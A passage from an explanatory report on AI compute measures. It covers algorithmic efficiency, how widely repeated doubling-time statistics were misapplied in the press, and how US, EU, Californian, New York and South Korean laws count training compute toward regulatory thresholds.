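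The choice of reference makes this worse. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models. Compared with LSTMs, the models' efficiency grows by 63% a year. Compared with ordinary Transformers, it is always twice as high and doesn't grow at all. Both results describe the same models, and neither is a mistake. (The constant factor of 2 is itself doubtful. Forethought cites studies that put the advantage of mixture-of-experts models at 7-fold or 20-fold, and growing with scale.)

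Better data fits the definition only loosely. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) compares Meta's Llama 2, trained mostly on random web pages, with Alibaba's Qwen3, trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Qwen3 does far better on benchmarks, but Llama 2 would probably answer questions about obscure forum posts from 2008 more accurately. Few people would miss that ability, but part of the measured gain comes from training models on material closer to the tests, and that part may not carry over to other tasks.

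Some of the best training data also comes from larger models. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. This apparent 30-fold gain in efficiency leaves out the compute used to train the original. Distillation can reach an existing level of performance with less compute, but a developer whose best model took 10^25 operations can't use it to get a better model from another 10^25. The formula for effective compute treats matching a model with less compute and surpassing it with the same compute as equivalent.

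The gains from post-training are even harder to express as a saving in training compute. Epoch AI puts the gain from early reasoning models at roughly 10-fold on some benchmarks, but these models also use much more compute each time they answer. Other changes give a model new abilities, such as processing images or using tools. No amount of extra pre-training on text would have given an older model those abilities, so there is no saving to calculate.

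Estimates of effective compute can also count the same gain twice. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about 4-fold a year, including gains from running models more efficiently on the hardware. Suppose a company buys more chips, its utilisation falls from 60% to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that Amodei might call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. But the company's training compute already includes the extra operations, so multiplying it by 1.5 would count them again.

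Effective compute is still somewhat useful as a rough summary of what happened at the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues dispute where the gains came from, but they also estimate that efficiency doubled about every year for developers who kept scaling up. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI calculates an efficiency gain of 2 to 5 times a year from the GPT models' MMLU scores.

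Nanochat, a small open-source model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, is a still simpler case. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a guess at the breakdown of this 600-fold saving: 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 2.5-fold from software that uses the hardware better, 5-fold from learning algorithms and 8-fold from data. Only the last two reduce the number of operations. Their combined effect is a 40-fold reduction in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year, which is close to Patel and Han's result for similarly small models.

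Predicting how soon other developers can afford a given capability requires knowing whether the saving depends on scale, but not whether it came from algorithms or data. A rate measured along the frontier is a poor guide to what a developer with a small, fixed budget will gain, or to how fast efficiency would improve if training runs stopped growing. Anson Ho concludes that efficiency probably improves several-fold each year, and adds that his best guess of tenfold might change from day to day.

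### Testing triggers in company policies

Three AI companies used effective compute in their early safety policies to decide when to test a model for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed the company to testing after every 4-fold increase. OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework of December 2023 set the interval at a 2-fold increase, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for testing after every 6-fold increase. All three companies have since revised their policies.

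If effective compute grows 15-fold a year (5-fold from training compute and 3-fold from algorithmic efficiency), it doubles in about three months, grows 4-fold in about six months and grows 6-fold in about eight. If a developer's training compute stays flat, a 4-fold increase in effective compute takes about 15 months when efficiency grows 3-fold a year, and about 7 months when it grows 10-fold.

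A company can estimate its own progress better than outsiders can, because it can train small models with old and new methods and compare them. But if the gains depend on scale, small models may not show how much a large one has improved. Progress in post-training is also hard to estimate. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's policy gives an informal estimate of threefold progress a year, with no reasoning. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned to test their models every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning, which they could do without measuring efficiency.

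## How public claims mix the measures up

Most people see compute statistics as a single number in a newspaper or policy article, often without its unit or the years it covers. Some of the most repeated numbers originally measured something different from what they now seem to describe.

### Doubling "every 100 days"

Ammanath (2024) wrote in *How to manage AI's energy demand*, an article for the World Economic Forum, that the computing power needed to sustain AI's rise doubles roughly every 100 days. Kemene, Valkhof and Greene-Dewasmes (2024) repeated this three months later in *AI and energy*, on the Forum's website, and kept it in an updated version that also discusses the Chinese model DeepSeek. Jassem (2024) repeated it that November in *Chart of the week*, in the newspaper The National. All three articles are about AI's energy use.

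Doubling every 100 days means growing about 12.6 times a year. No current estimate of growth in training compute or chip sales is that high, but OpenAI's 2018 figure is close, with a doubling time of 3.4 months, or about 103 days.

A survey of computer science probably connects OpenAI's 3.4 months to the Forum's 100 days. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Intelligent Computing*, wrote in their introduction that the computing power required for AI "is doubling every 100 days". They gave no source there, but later in the survey they cite OpenAI's analysis and its 3.4 months. The news site TerraDaily repeated the 100 days in an article about the survey. The Forum's wording resembles both, but that resemblance is the only evidence that Ammanath took the number from either.

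Zhu and colleagues also wrote that the computing power required would grow more than a million-fold in five years, but their own doubling time gives about 310,000-fold. A million-fold increase would need a doubling every 92 days.

As the number spread, it hardly changed, but writers applied it to different quantities. OpenAI had measured the compute used in "the largest AI training runs". *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the main part of that analysis, explained that the aim was to measure the compute used for a single model, not the capacity of the biggest data centre, and warned that compute per model "differs greatly from total bulk compute". Zhu and colleagues wrote about the computing power required for AI in general. TerraDaily wrote about the capacity needed to power AI applications, which sounds more like inference than training.

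Energy use depends on total computing, and in 2018 the largest training runs were a tiny part of it. OpenAI believed that these runs used hardware costing less than $10 million, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. Most neural-network computing already went to inference. A training run that small could grow tenfold without noticeably affecting anyone's electricity supply. Ammanath's own article attributes only about 20% of AI's environmental footprint to training.

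The same article puts growth in energy use for AI tasks at 26–36% a year. If compute had grown 12.6-fold a year while energy use grew at that rate, chips would have had to do nine to ten times as much work per unit of energy each year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that performance per watt in leading systems improved only 1.34-fold a year, so the two growth rates can't both describe the same machines. Ammanath only listed them together, but Jassem joined them with "This means", as if the slower rate followed from the faster one.

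Chip sales provide another check. The quarterly estimates in Epoch AI's database add up to about 2.5 million H100-equivalents sold between the start of 2022 and March 2024, just before Ammanath's article. By the end of 2025 the total was about 20 million, an eightfold increase in 21 months. If it had doubled every 100 days, it would have grown 84-fold, to more than 200 million.

Electricity use grows more slowly still. In its central projection, the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* has data centres' electricity use growing 14% a year, from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to about 950 in 2030. These figures cover all data centres, including the many that do little AI work. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the power needs of leading AI supercomputers doubled every year, while their computing speed grew 2.5-fold a year. A forecast of electricity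 demand therefore needs a growth rate for power, or at least growth rates for total compute and efficiency.

Bain's *How Can We Meet AI's Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025) similarly moves from compute to power. Bain estimates that AI's need for compute is growing at more than twice the rate of Moore's law, and expects it to add close to 100 gigawatts to American power demand by 2030. If Moore's law means doubling every two years, twice that rate means doubling every year. Almost every measure of AI growth exceeds that rate, including new compute at 2.5 times a year and training compute at 5 times a year. But these two rates would imply very different amounts of electricity, and neither is enough to calculate how many gigawatts the country needs.

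*From the Pursuit of Universal AGI Architecture to Systematic Approach* (2023) applies OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time for training compute to "each new AI model", although OpenAI based that figure on 15 results chosen partly because they used a lot of compute. The paper also gives a doubling time of two months since 2020, which means 64-fold growth a year. At that rate, training compute would have grown from GPT-3's level to about 4 × 10^28 FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is almost 2,000 times lower.

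### Three doublings in seven months

At least three AI statistics have had a doubling time of seven months, and only two of them measure computing power.

The third comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. Its researchers timed human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gave the same tasks to AI agents. They measured the length of task, in human working time, that an agent could complete with a 50% chance of success. METR (2026) reports that this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. An agent might finish a task that takes a human four hours in ten minutes, and METR's figure doesn't show how much compute the agent used.

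METR is fairly open about how rough the figure is. The trend depends somewhat on which tasks are in the set. Of the 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. Even after it added more long tasks in January 2026, the upper end of its interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate.

News reports left out the unit, which was hours of human work. Semafor's *Large language models improving exponentially, report finds* (2025) said that language models' "abilities are doubling every seven months", and compared this with chips, which double in power about every two years. But hours of human work and chip power have no common scale, so it means little to say that one outpaces the other. A model that can do a two-hour task instead of a one-hour task isn't necessarily twice as able.

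*Bigger than COVID?*, a Sky News article (Manthorpe, 2025), says METR's data suggests that AI is "doubling capacity every seven months". It later explains that the data covers only software development and a 50% success rate. The article also quotes Marc Warner, head of the AI company Faculty, who expects the growth to stop because there won't be enough energy to train the models. He may be right, but METR's trend line can't show when that will happen. Predicting the date would also require an estimate of how much training compute, and then how much energy, is needed for each doubling of task length.

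Six weeks after Manthorpe's article, Epoch AI published "Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months". In both, AI "capacity" doubles every seven months, but the unit is hours of human work in the first and H100-equivalents in the second. Epoch AI's headline also suggests growth in the total stock of computing capacity, but the trend in Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* is in quarterly sales. Epoch AI updated the figure in October 2026 under a clearer title, listed in its *AI chips* as "New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months".

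Nine months produces another coincidence, because *Trends in AI Supercomputers* had found the same doubling time for the speed of the leading AI supercomputers.

| What doubled | Doubling time | Years covered | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of task an AI agent can complete | 7 months | 2019–2025 | Hours of human work |
| AI chips sold each quarter | 7 months | Since 2022 | H100-equivalents |
| Record for the largest data centre | 7 months | Since August 2024 | H100-equivalents |
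| AI chips sold each quarter | 9 months | Since 2024 | H100-equivalents |
| Speed of leading AI supercomputers | 9 months | Up to March 2025 | 16-bit FLOP/s |

The three seven-month doubling times diverged in 2026, when they should have moved together if one process lay behind them. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reported in April that task length was now doubling every three to four months, while the updated rate for chip sales was slower than before. More compute surely helps to make better agents, but the doubling times were equal only because of the years and units that researchers chose.

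The consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions used the chip figure for legal advice. Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Compute Is Doubling Every 7 Months* (2026) warns companies that models now below the EU's threshold for systemic risk may soon cross it, because compute doubles every seven months. But the threshold counts the operations used to train one model, and chip sales don't determine how many operations a developer chooses to use. Suppose a company's largest model took 2 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of the threshold. At the chip-sales rate of 3.3 times a year its models would reach the threshold in 16 months, and at the frontier rate of 5 times a year in 12. A company that always trains models of the same size would never reach it. (The consultancy also cites Article 6 of the AI Act, which is about high-risk systems. The threshold is in Article 51.)

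Tech Jacks Solutions also attaches a caveat from a different dataset to the seven-month figure. It cautions that the figure covers only 10–20% of the world's computing clusters, so the true total must be larger. Epoch AI gives that coverage for its list of GPU clusters, but it calculated the seven-month figure from the sales of the main chip makers. A reader who applied the caveat would multiply a nearly complete total by five or ten.

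Tech Jacks Solutions also cites news of individual data centres, four data points in six weeks, as confirmation that the chip trend "isn't slowing". Large sites take years to plan and build, so a few can open in a year when chip sales slow. Growth in chip sales had slowed sharply after 2023.

Describing a Stanford report, Business Today (2026) wrote that global AI computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year and reached "17.1 million GPUs by early 2026". This mixes a flow with a stock, since 3.3 is the growth in sales and 17.1 million is the total stock. The unit is also wrong. It should be H100-equivalents, as the article makes clear a few lines later. The number of actual chips can be very different. In the first quarter of 2024, the companies in Epoch AI's database sold about 1.4 million chips, equivalent to only 0.8 million H100s. These figures exclude Amazon, whose data Epoch AI later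 corrected. For Blackwell chips, the number of chips is lower than the number of H100-equivalents.

### Powers of ten and a figure without a source

Sometimes nobody has misunderstood anything and the number is simply wrong. The Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI safety, keeps a machine-made copy of Epoch AI's dashboard from February 2026. Four of the growth rates in it are impossible:

| What grows | Epoch AI's yearly factor | Number in the copy |
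|---|---|---|
| Stock of Nvidia chips | 2.3 | 199.5 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.37 | 23.4 |
| Training compute | 5 | 100,000 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3 | 1,000 |

Each number in the last column is 10 raised to the power of the number before it. For example, 10^2.3 is 199.5 and 10^1.37 is 23.4. (The copy also puts a percent sign after the 1,000.)

The cause is probably the dashboard's choice of units. Epoch AI lets readers see each trend as a yearly factor, a doubling time or orders of magnitude a year. To turn orders of magnitude into a factor, software raises 10 to that power, so 0.7 becomes 5. If it does the same to a number that is already a factor, 5 becomes 100,000. The copy also lost the numbers in the confidence intervals, leaving only "90% confidence interval: to". With those numbers, a reader might have noticed that something was off.

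Someone who knows the field would see the error at once. If the world's stock of 20 million H100-equivalents grew 199.5-fold in a year, the new ones would cost about $100 trillion at 2025 prices, roughly the world's annual economic output. If performance per dollar grew 23.4-fold a year, the computing power of a $26,000 H100 would cost about $2 after three years. But 23.4 does not seem absurd to someone who has read that AI is growing explosively, and the wiki later repeated it as "23 times per year". The wiki lists five of its pages as citing the copy, including one on compute thresholds.

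The error in Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 2026* (2026) is harder to trace. The article cites Epoch AI as finding that median frontier training compute grew about 44-fold a year between 2023 and 2026, but states that it has no working link to the source. Epoch AI's published rate is fivefold a year, with an interval of 4 to 6. If compute had grown 44-fold a year from the estimate for GPT-4, a training run in March 2026 would have used about 2 × 10^30 FLOP. The largest known run, Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 3,600 times less.

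The article is inconsistent about what the 44 means. In its summary, compute is growing "44 times faster" than before 2023, when the rate was 3.8 times a year. Taken literally, that would be 167 times a year. The 44 may be 4.4 with the decimal point missing, since 4.4 is within Epoch AI's interval. Or compute may have grown 44-fold over all three years, which would be about 3.5 times a year. Without the source, both explanations are guesses.

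Several other numbers in the article, such as the 37% yearly gain in performance per dollar, are close to figures that Epoch AI did publish, which makes the 44 look more trustworthy than it is. The article also reports that the number of models above 10^25 FLOP rose from 12 to more than 30 in 12 days, though it says a change in counting may be responsible. That is much the more likely explanation, because Epoch AI had already listed 33 such models in mid-2025.

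### The price of a given level of AI

The claim that "AI is getting cheaper" can mislead in a similar way, because it may refer to the price of hardware or of a model's output. Epoch AI found that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Chip performance per dollar has grown by a factor of only 1.49 a year.

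The two rates are so far apart because a customer who wants a fixed level of performance can switch models. Suppose only one model can pass a test, and it costs $20 per million tokens. A year later, a much smaller model passes it for $2. The price of that level of performance has fallen tenfold, even if chips haven't improved and the first developer still charges $20 for its best model.

Better chips explain only part of the fall in prices. If sellers passed on the whole 1.49-fold gain, the remaining fall would be 6-fold a year at the low end of Epoch AI's range and about 600-fold at the high end. On a logarithmic scale, chips would account for 18% of the slowest decline and 6% of the fastest. The rest has to come from smaller or better-trained models, software that runs them more efficiently, or developers accepting lower profits, and price data alone can't show how much each contributed.

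Quoting any single rate can mislead because the range is so wide. Small models may easily match last year's frontier performance this year, and the price of that performance then collapses. The highest rates can't last, since two years of 900-fold annual declines would cut a price of $10 to about a thousandth of a cent. A customer's bill also depends on how many tokens the model uses. Reasoning models use many more per answer, so spending can rise while the price per token falls.

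A fall in output prices also doesn't show how fast training gets cheaper. A developer who wants to train a model with 10^26 operations has to pay for all of them, whatever other companies charge for answers from smaller models. How fast that cost falls depends on the 1.49 rate and any change in number format.

Chip makers also claim gains in running models that are well above the gain in peak speed. Kemene and colleagues repeat Nvidia's claim that its new "superchip" can run generative AI 30 times better while using 25 times less energy, but they don't mention what Nvidia compared it with. The Blackwell chips that Nvidia introduced that year have about 2.5 times the peak 8-bit speed of an H100. Most of a 30-fold gain would therefore have to come from other changes, such as number formats with fewer bits, more memory, faster links, or using two chips as one. The claim could be true of a particular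 task and still be useless for estimating how much faster a training run would be.

### Ten yottaFLOPS

To identify a compute figure, a reader usually needs to know six things: what it counts, whether that is a stock or a flow, which years it covers, which number format it is based on, whether it adjusts for quality, and where it comes from. One claim to check against this list is a forecast by Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive. According to the technology site Wccftech, she said the world would need more than 10 yottaFLOPS of computing power by the end of the decade.

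| Question | Su's forecast |
|---|---|
| What does it count? | Computing speed: 10 yottaFLOPS is 10^25 operations per second |
| Stock or flow? | A stock, the speed of all the chips needed at one time |
| Which years? | The next five, to about 2030 |
| Which number format? | Not given |
| Any adjustment for quality? | None given, so memory and links between chips don't count |
| Where does it come from? | A forecast of demand by the head of a company that sells AI chips |

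The EU's threshold is also 10^25, but it is a total number of operations, which chips with a combined speed of 10 yottaFLOPS could in theory perform in one second. The 10 yottaFLOPS figure also refers to what the world will need, which nobody can measure, rather than what chip makers will build.

The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 had a combined peak speed of about 4 × 10^22 operations per second with 8-bit numbers. If Su also meant 8-bit numbers, the stock would have to grow 250-fold in five years to reach her figure, or by a factor of 3.0 each year. That is about as fast as it grew in 2025, when it tripled.

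Today's chips are half as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, so the same target would require growth of 3.5 times a year. If Su meant 4-bit numbers, and future chips handle these three times as fast as 8-bit ones, as Nvidia's GB300 does, growth of 2.4 times a year would be enough. Counting sparse operations, as Nvidia often does in its data sheets, would lower that to 2.1. Over five years, growth of 3.5 times a year produces about 12 times as much computing power as growth of 2.1.

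## What the legal thresholds count

The US federal government, the EU, California, New York and South Korea have adopted AI rules that depend on how many operations it took to train a model. The EU set its threshold at 10^25 operations, and the others set theirs at 10^26. The rules also differ in which operations count and in what a developer above the threshold has to do.

| Rule | Threshold | Operations counted | Who has duties | Status |
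|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26, or 10^23 for biological models | Training, not defined further | Companies developing the models | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | More than 10^25 | Everything that adds to the model's capabilities, with exceptions | Providers that put models on the EU market | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 | First training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | Developers, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
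| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Same as California | Same as California | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 | Cumulative training compute | Operators of systems that affect Korean users or markets | In force since January 2026 |

### The American order of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) required the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Developers had to report their training plans, their protections for the model's weights (its trained parameters) and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour out of the model. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Both thresholds applied until the Secretary set more detailed conditions. The order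 didn't specify whether training included fine-tuning or the generation of synthetic data.

The order separately required anyone who acquired or owned a computing cluster with a theoretical top speed of 10^20 operations per second to report its location and total computing power. This applied only if the machines were in one data centre, with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. The order didn't specify a number format, so the threshold could mean about 50,000 H100s using 8-bit numbers or 100,000 using 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that speed would perform 10^26 operations in 29 days.

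The order combined the two tests for foreign customers of American cloud companies. A cloud company would have had to report a customer's training run only if the run took more than 10^26 operations and used a cluster of that speed. The lawyer Zach Harned warned in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that developers could avoid the cluster test by spreading training over several smaller sites. Harned describes the combined test as applying to the 10^26 threshold in general, but an American developer had to report a model above that threshold regardless of where it was trained or on what cluster.

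President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act uses training compute only as evidence of a model's capabilities. Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51(2), the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. The Commission can also use other criteria to designate a model below the threshold.

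The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how the Commission applies the Act. The Commission bases its enforcement on them, but they don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

A provider should estimate the model's total before it starts the main pre-training run. If the estimate is above 10^25, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission, giving the number to two significant figures and explaining how it was calculated. If the estimate is lower, the provider has to keep tracking the total. The count covers the model's whole life, including any further training by the same provider after release, so a provider can't reset the total by calling an update a new model. This goes a little further than the Act's preamble, which says the count covers methods that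 improve a model "prior to deployment".

The provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission, for example with benchmark results showing that the model is well behind the best ones. It has to supply the evidence, and its duties apply while the Commission decides. It can't rely on safety measures, because the Commission treats them as ways to manage a systemic risk, not as proof that there is none. The model is compared with "the most advanced models", which keep improving, so an argument that fails one year might succeed later.

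Providers of systemic-risk models have to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. They also lose the Act's exemptions for open-source models. The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2, 2026.

### What goes into the European total

An annex to the guidelines explains how to count. As a general rule, a provider should include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The annex then gives examples:

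| Compute used for | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including data later discarded | Yes |
| Training the existing weights that a model starts from or merges | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a parent model for distillation | No |
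| Training auxiliary models, such as the reward models used in reinforcement learning | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |
| Research that helps only through what people learn from it, including failed data experiments | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

Discarded data can add a lot to the compute total. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and the compute used to generate all 100 counts. If a model generates its own training data and the developer keeps a tenth of it, generating each kept token takes 20 FLOP per parameter (2 for each of ten tokens), while training on it takes 6.

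The exclusion of parent models leaves open a workaround that Harned described before the guidelines came out. A company could train a large model with more than 10^25 operations, never offer it in the EU, and use it to train a smaller model that stays below the threshold. The large model's training wouldn't count towards the smaller model's total. Any non-public text that the large model generates for the smaller one would count, though, and the Commission could still designate the smaller model if it were capable enough.

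Harned also asked how the law would treat merged models, which combine the weights of several others. The annex requires adding up the compute used to build all of those models. It doesn't mention Harned's other example, a "mixture of agents", in which separate models improve on each other's answers without sharing any weights. Six openly available models combined in this way scored higher than GPT-4o on one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0.

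The last exclusion in the table is recomputation. Some developers discard intermediate results from the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. If they repeat the whole forward pass, the chips perform 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6, a third more. A provider that multiplies its chips' actual speed by the length of the run would count this extra work, although it doesn't have to.

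Providers can count operations, track their hardware or use any other method, as long as they document their assumptions and believe the result is accurate to within 30%. Outsiders can't be as precise, and even Epoch AI's "confident" estimates may be off by a factor of 3. A provider's estimate of exactly 10^25, right at the threshold, would still meet the accuracy rule if the true total were 1.3 × 10^25.

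### One model, two totals

Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^24 operations for pre-training, 2 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning, and another 2 × 10^24 to generate synthetic data that it keeps private. A model with 150 billion parameters could generate almost 7 trillion tokens with that last amount, including tokens the developer discards.

| Part of the work | Operations | EU guidelines | Epoch AI |
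|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7 × 10^24 | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 × 10^24 | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data | 2 × 10^24 | Counts | Doesn't count |
| Total | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^24 |

The developer must notify the Commission, but anyone counting models above 10^25 with Epoch AI's method would miss this one. The main column of Epoch AI's database could show an even lower figure, 7 × 10^24, if the developer described the reinforcement learning as fine-tuning.

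Small changes would put the model below the European threshold too. An estimate of 8.5 × 10^24 would be within the 30% margin, because the true total is only 29% higher. A developer that made this estimate in good faith would conclude that it had nothing to report. The total itself would fall to 9 × 10^24 if the synthetic data were publicly accessible. The Commission excludes such data because a developer collecting text from the internet may not be able to tell it apart from other public text. This makes less sense when the developer published the data itself and knows where it came from, but the annex has no separate rule for that case.

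### Microsoft's objection to counting synthetic data

While the Commission was drafting the guidelines, Microsoft asked it to leave synthetic data out. Microsoft set out its arguments in *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, which its German subsidiary sent to Germany's economy ministry in June 2025, according to the German parliament's lobbying register (Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025)).

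Microsoft argued that the compute used to generate data has no direct connection to the data that ends up in training. Developers rarely train on all of a synthetic dataset, and Microsoft considered it technically infeasible to calculate how much compute went into the part they used.

The final guidelines avoid that calculation by counting the whole dataset, which isn't what Microsoft wanted. They leave a similar problem unsolved. Discarded samples count if they come from a process that produced training data, but a failed experiment doesn't count if the developer discards all its results. Someone has to decide whether a bad batch was part of a successful process or a separate failed experiment. The annex also doesn't explain how to divide the compute if a developer uses one dataset to train several models.

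Ignoring synthetic data altogether would be odd, however, because a developer could then move compute out of the count by using more to prepare better data and less to train on it. Developers who kept records can also estimate the compute used to generate the data fairly easily from the size of the generating model and the number of tokens it produced.

Microsoft also objected to how the draft treated small changes to models just below the threshold. A company that fine-tuned such a model could have become responsible for a systemic-risk model because the combined compute passed 10^25. Microsoft thought this might discourage companies from making minor safety improvements. The final guidelines use a different test, based on the size of the modification.

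### The one-third rule and the 10^23 line

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the new one is too, and the company has to notify the Commission. The Commission chose a relative limit because training on the same amount of extra data takes more compute with a larger model.

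Few companies are likely to reach that limit soon, because fine-tuning usually takes a much smaller share (about 14% in Heim and Koessler's largest case).

But the original developer may not have published its total. If the company doesn't know the total and can't estimate it, the limit becomes a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a systemic-risk model. For a model of Grok 4's size, 5 × 10^26 operations, that is about 50 times lower than a third of the actual total, which would be 1.7 × 10^26.

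The guidelines also use compute to decide whether a model is "general-purpose". The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Providers of these models have to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. At Clark's 2024 prices, 10^23 operations would cost about $70,000, so this threshold affects far more developers than the higher one.

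The Commission's draft had proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission removed several models from its list of examples because academics and non-profits had trained them purely for research, and then raised the figure.

The Act's preamble describes a general-purpose model as one with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data, and 10^23 operations is meant to be typical of a model of that size. The eight examples in the annex show that parameter count and training compute are only loosely related. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10^22 operations, which is below the threshold, while training one with 600 million took 1.3 × 10^23 because its developer used 11 times as much data.

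The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 operations is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and a model below 10^23 may qualify if it is unusually versatile. Only compute that directly updates the parameters counts towards the 10^23 threshold, whereas the higher European threshold also includes compute used to generate synthetic data.

### California and New York

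The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The operation count must include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

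The law doesn't mention synthetic data. If the model in the example were ten times larger, its total would be 9 × 10^25 without the synthetic data and 1.1 × 10^26 with it, so counting the synthetic data would bring the model under the law. A developer would have a reasonable case for leaving it out, because synthetic data is usually made before training and isn't a modification of the model, though the list of what the total "shall include" may not be complete. California has no equivalent of the European annex to settle the question, and the law sets no margin of error.

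The law covers a developer as soon as it starts training a model intending to use that much compute. All frontier developers have to publish basic information about a new model when they release it. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They also can't punish certain employees for reporting serious dangers.

A developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish summaries of their risk assessments for each new model. The law defines catastrophic risks as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Only large developers face the law's civil penalty of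 up to $1 million per violation. A start-up with little revenue could train a model with 10^27 operations and still be exempt from most of these provisions.

The law is less clear about companies that modify other developers' models. If a company uses 10^24 operations to fine-tune an open model that took 2 × 10^26, the result is still a frontier model. But a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold, and this company used only about a two-hundredth of the total. The most natural reading is that the company isn't covered. The EU's one-third rule would usually give the same result, but it sets an explicit numerical cutoff.

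New York's RAISE Act originally used compute to decide which developers were large. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced the compute test with California's revenue test. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

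The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), copies California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word, so it has the same gap on synthetic data. The duties are similar too, but developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of California's 15 days. Large developers also have to register with a new state office every two years and pay a share of its costs. The law exempts accredited New York universities when they are doing academic research.

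### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its implementing decree took effect on January 22, 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The law firm Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) puts the threshold at 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute. Operators of systems that meet it may have to manage risks throughout the system's life, protect users and report the results to the science ministry. The law also covers foreign companies whose systems affect people or markets in South Korea.

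Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft ministry notice that combines the 10^26 compute threshold with criteria based on risk. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported that the technical criteria would apply to very few models. It contrasted them with the EU's focus on how people use AI, but the EU also regulates the largest models, with a compute threshold one-tenth of South Korea's.

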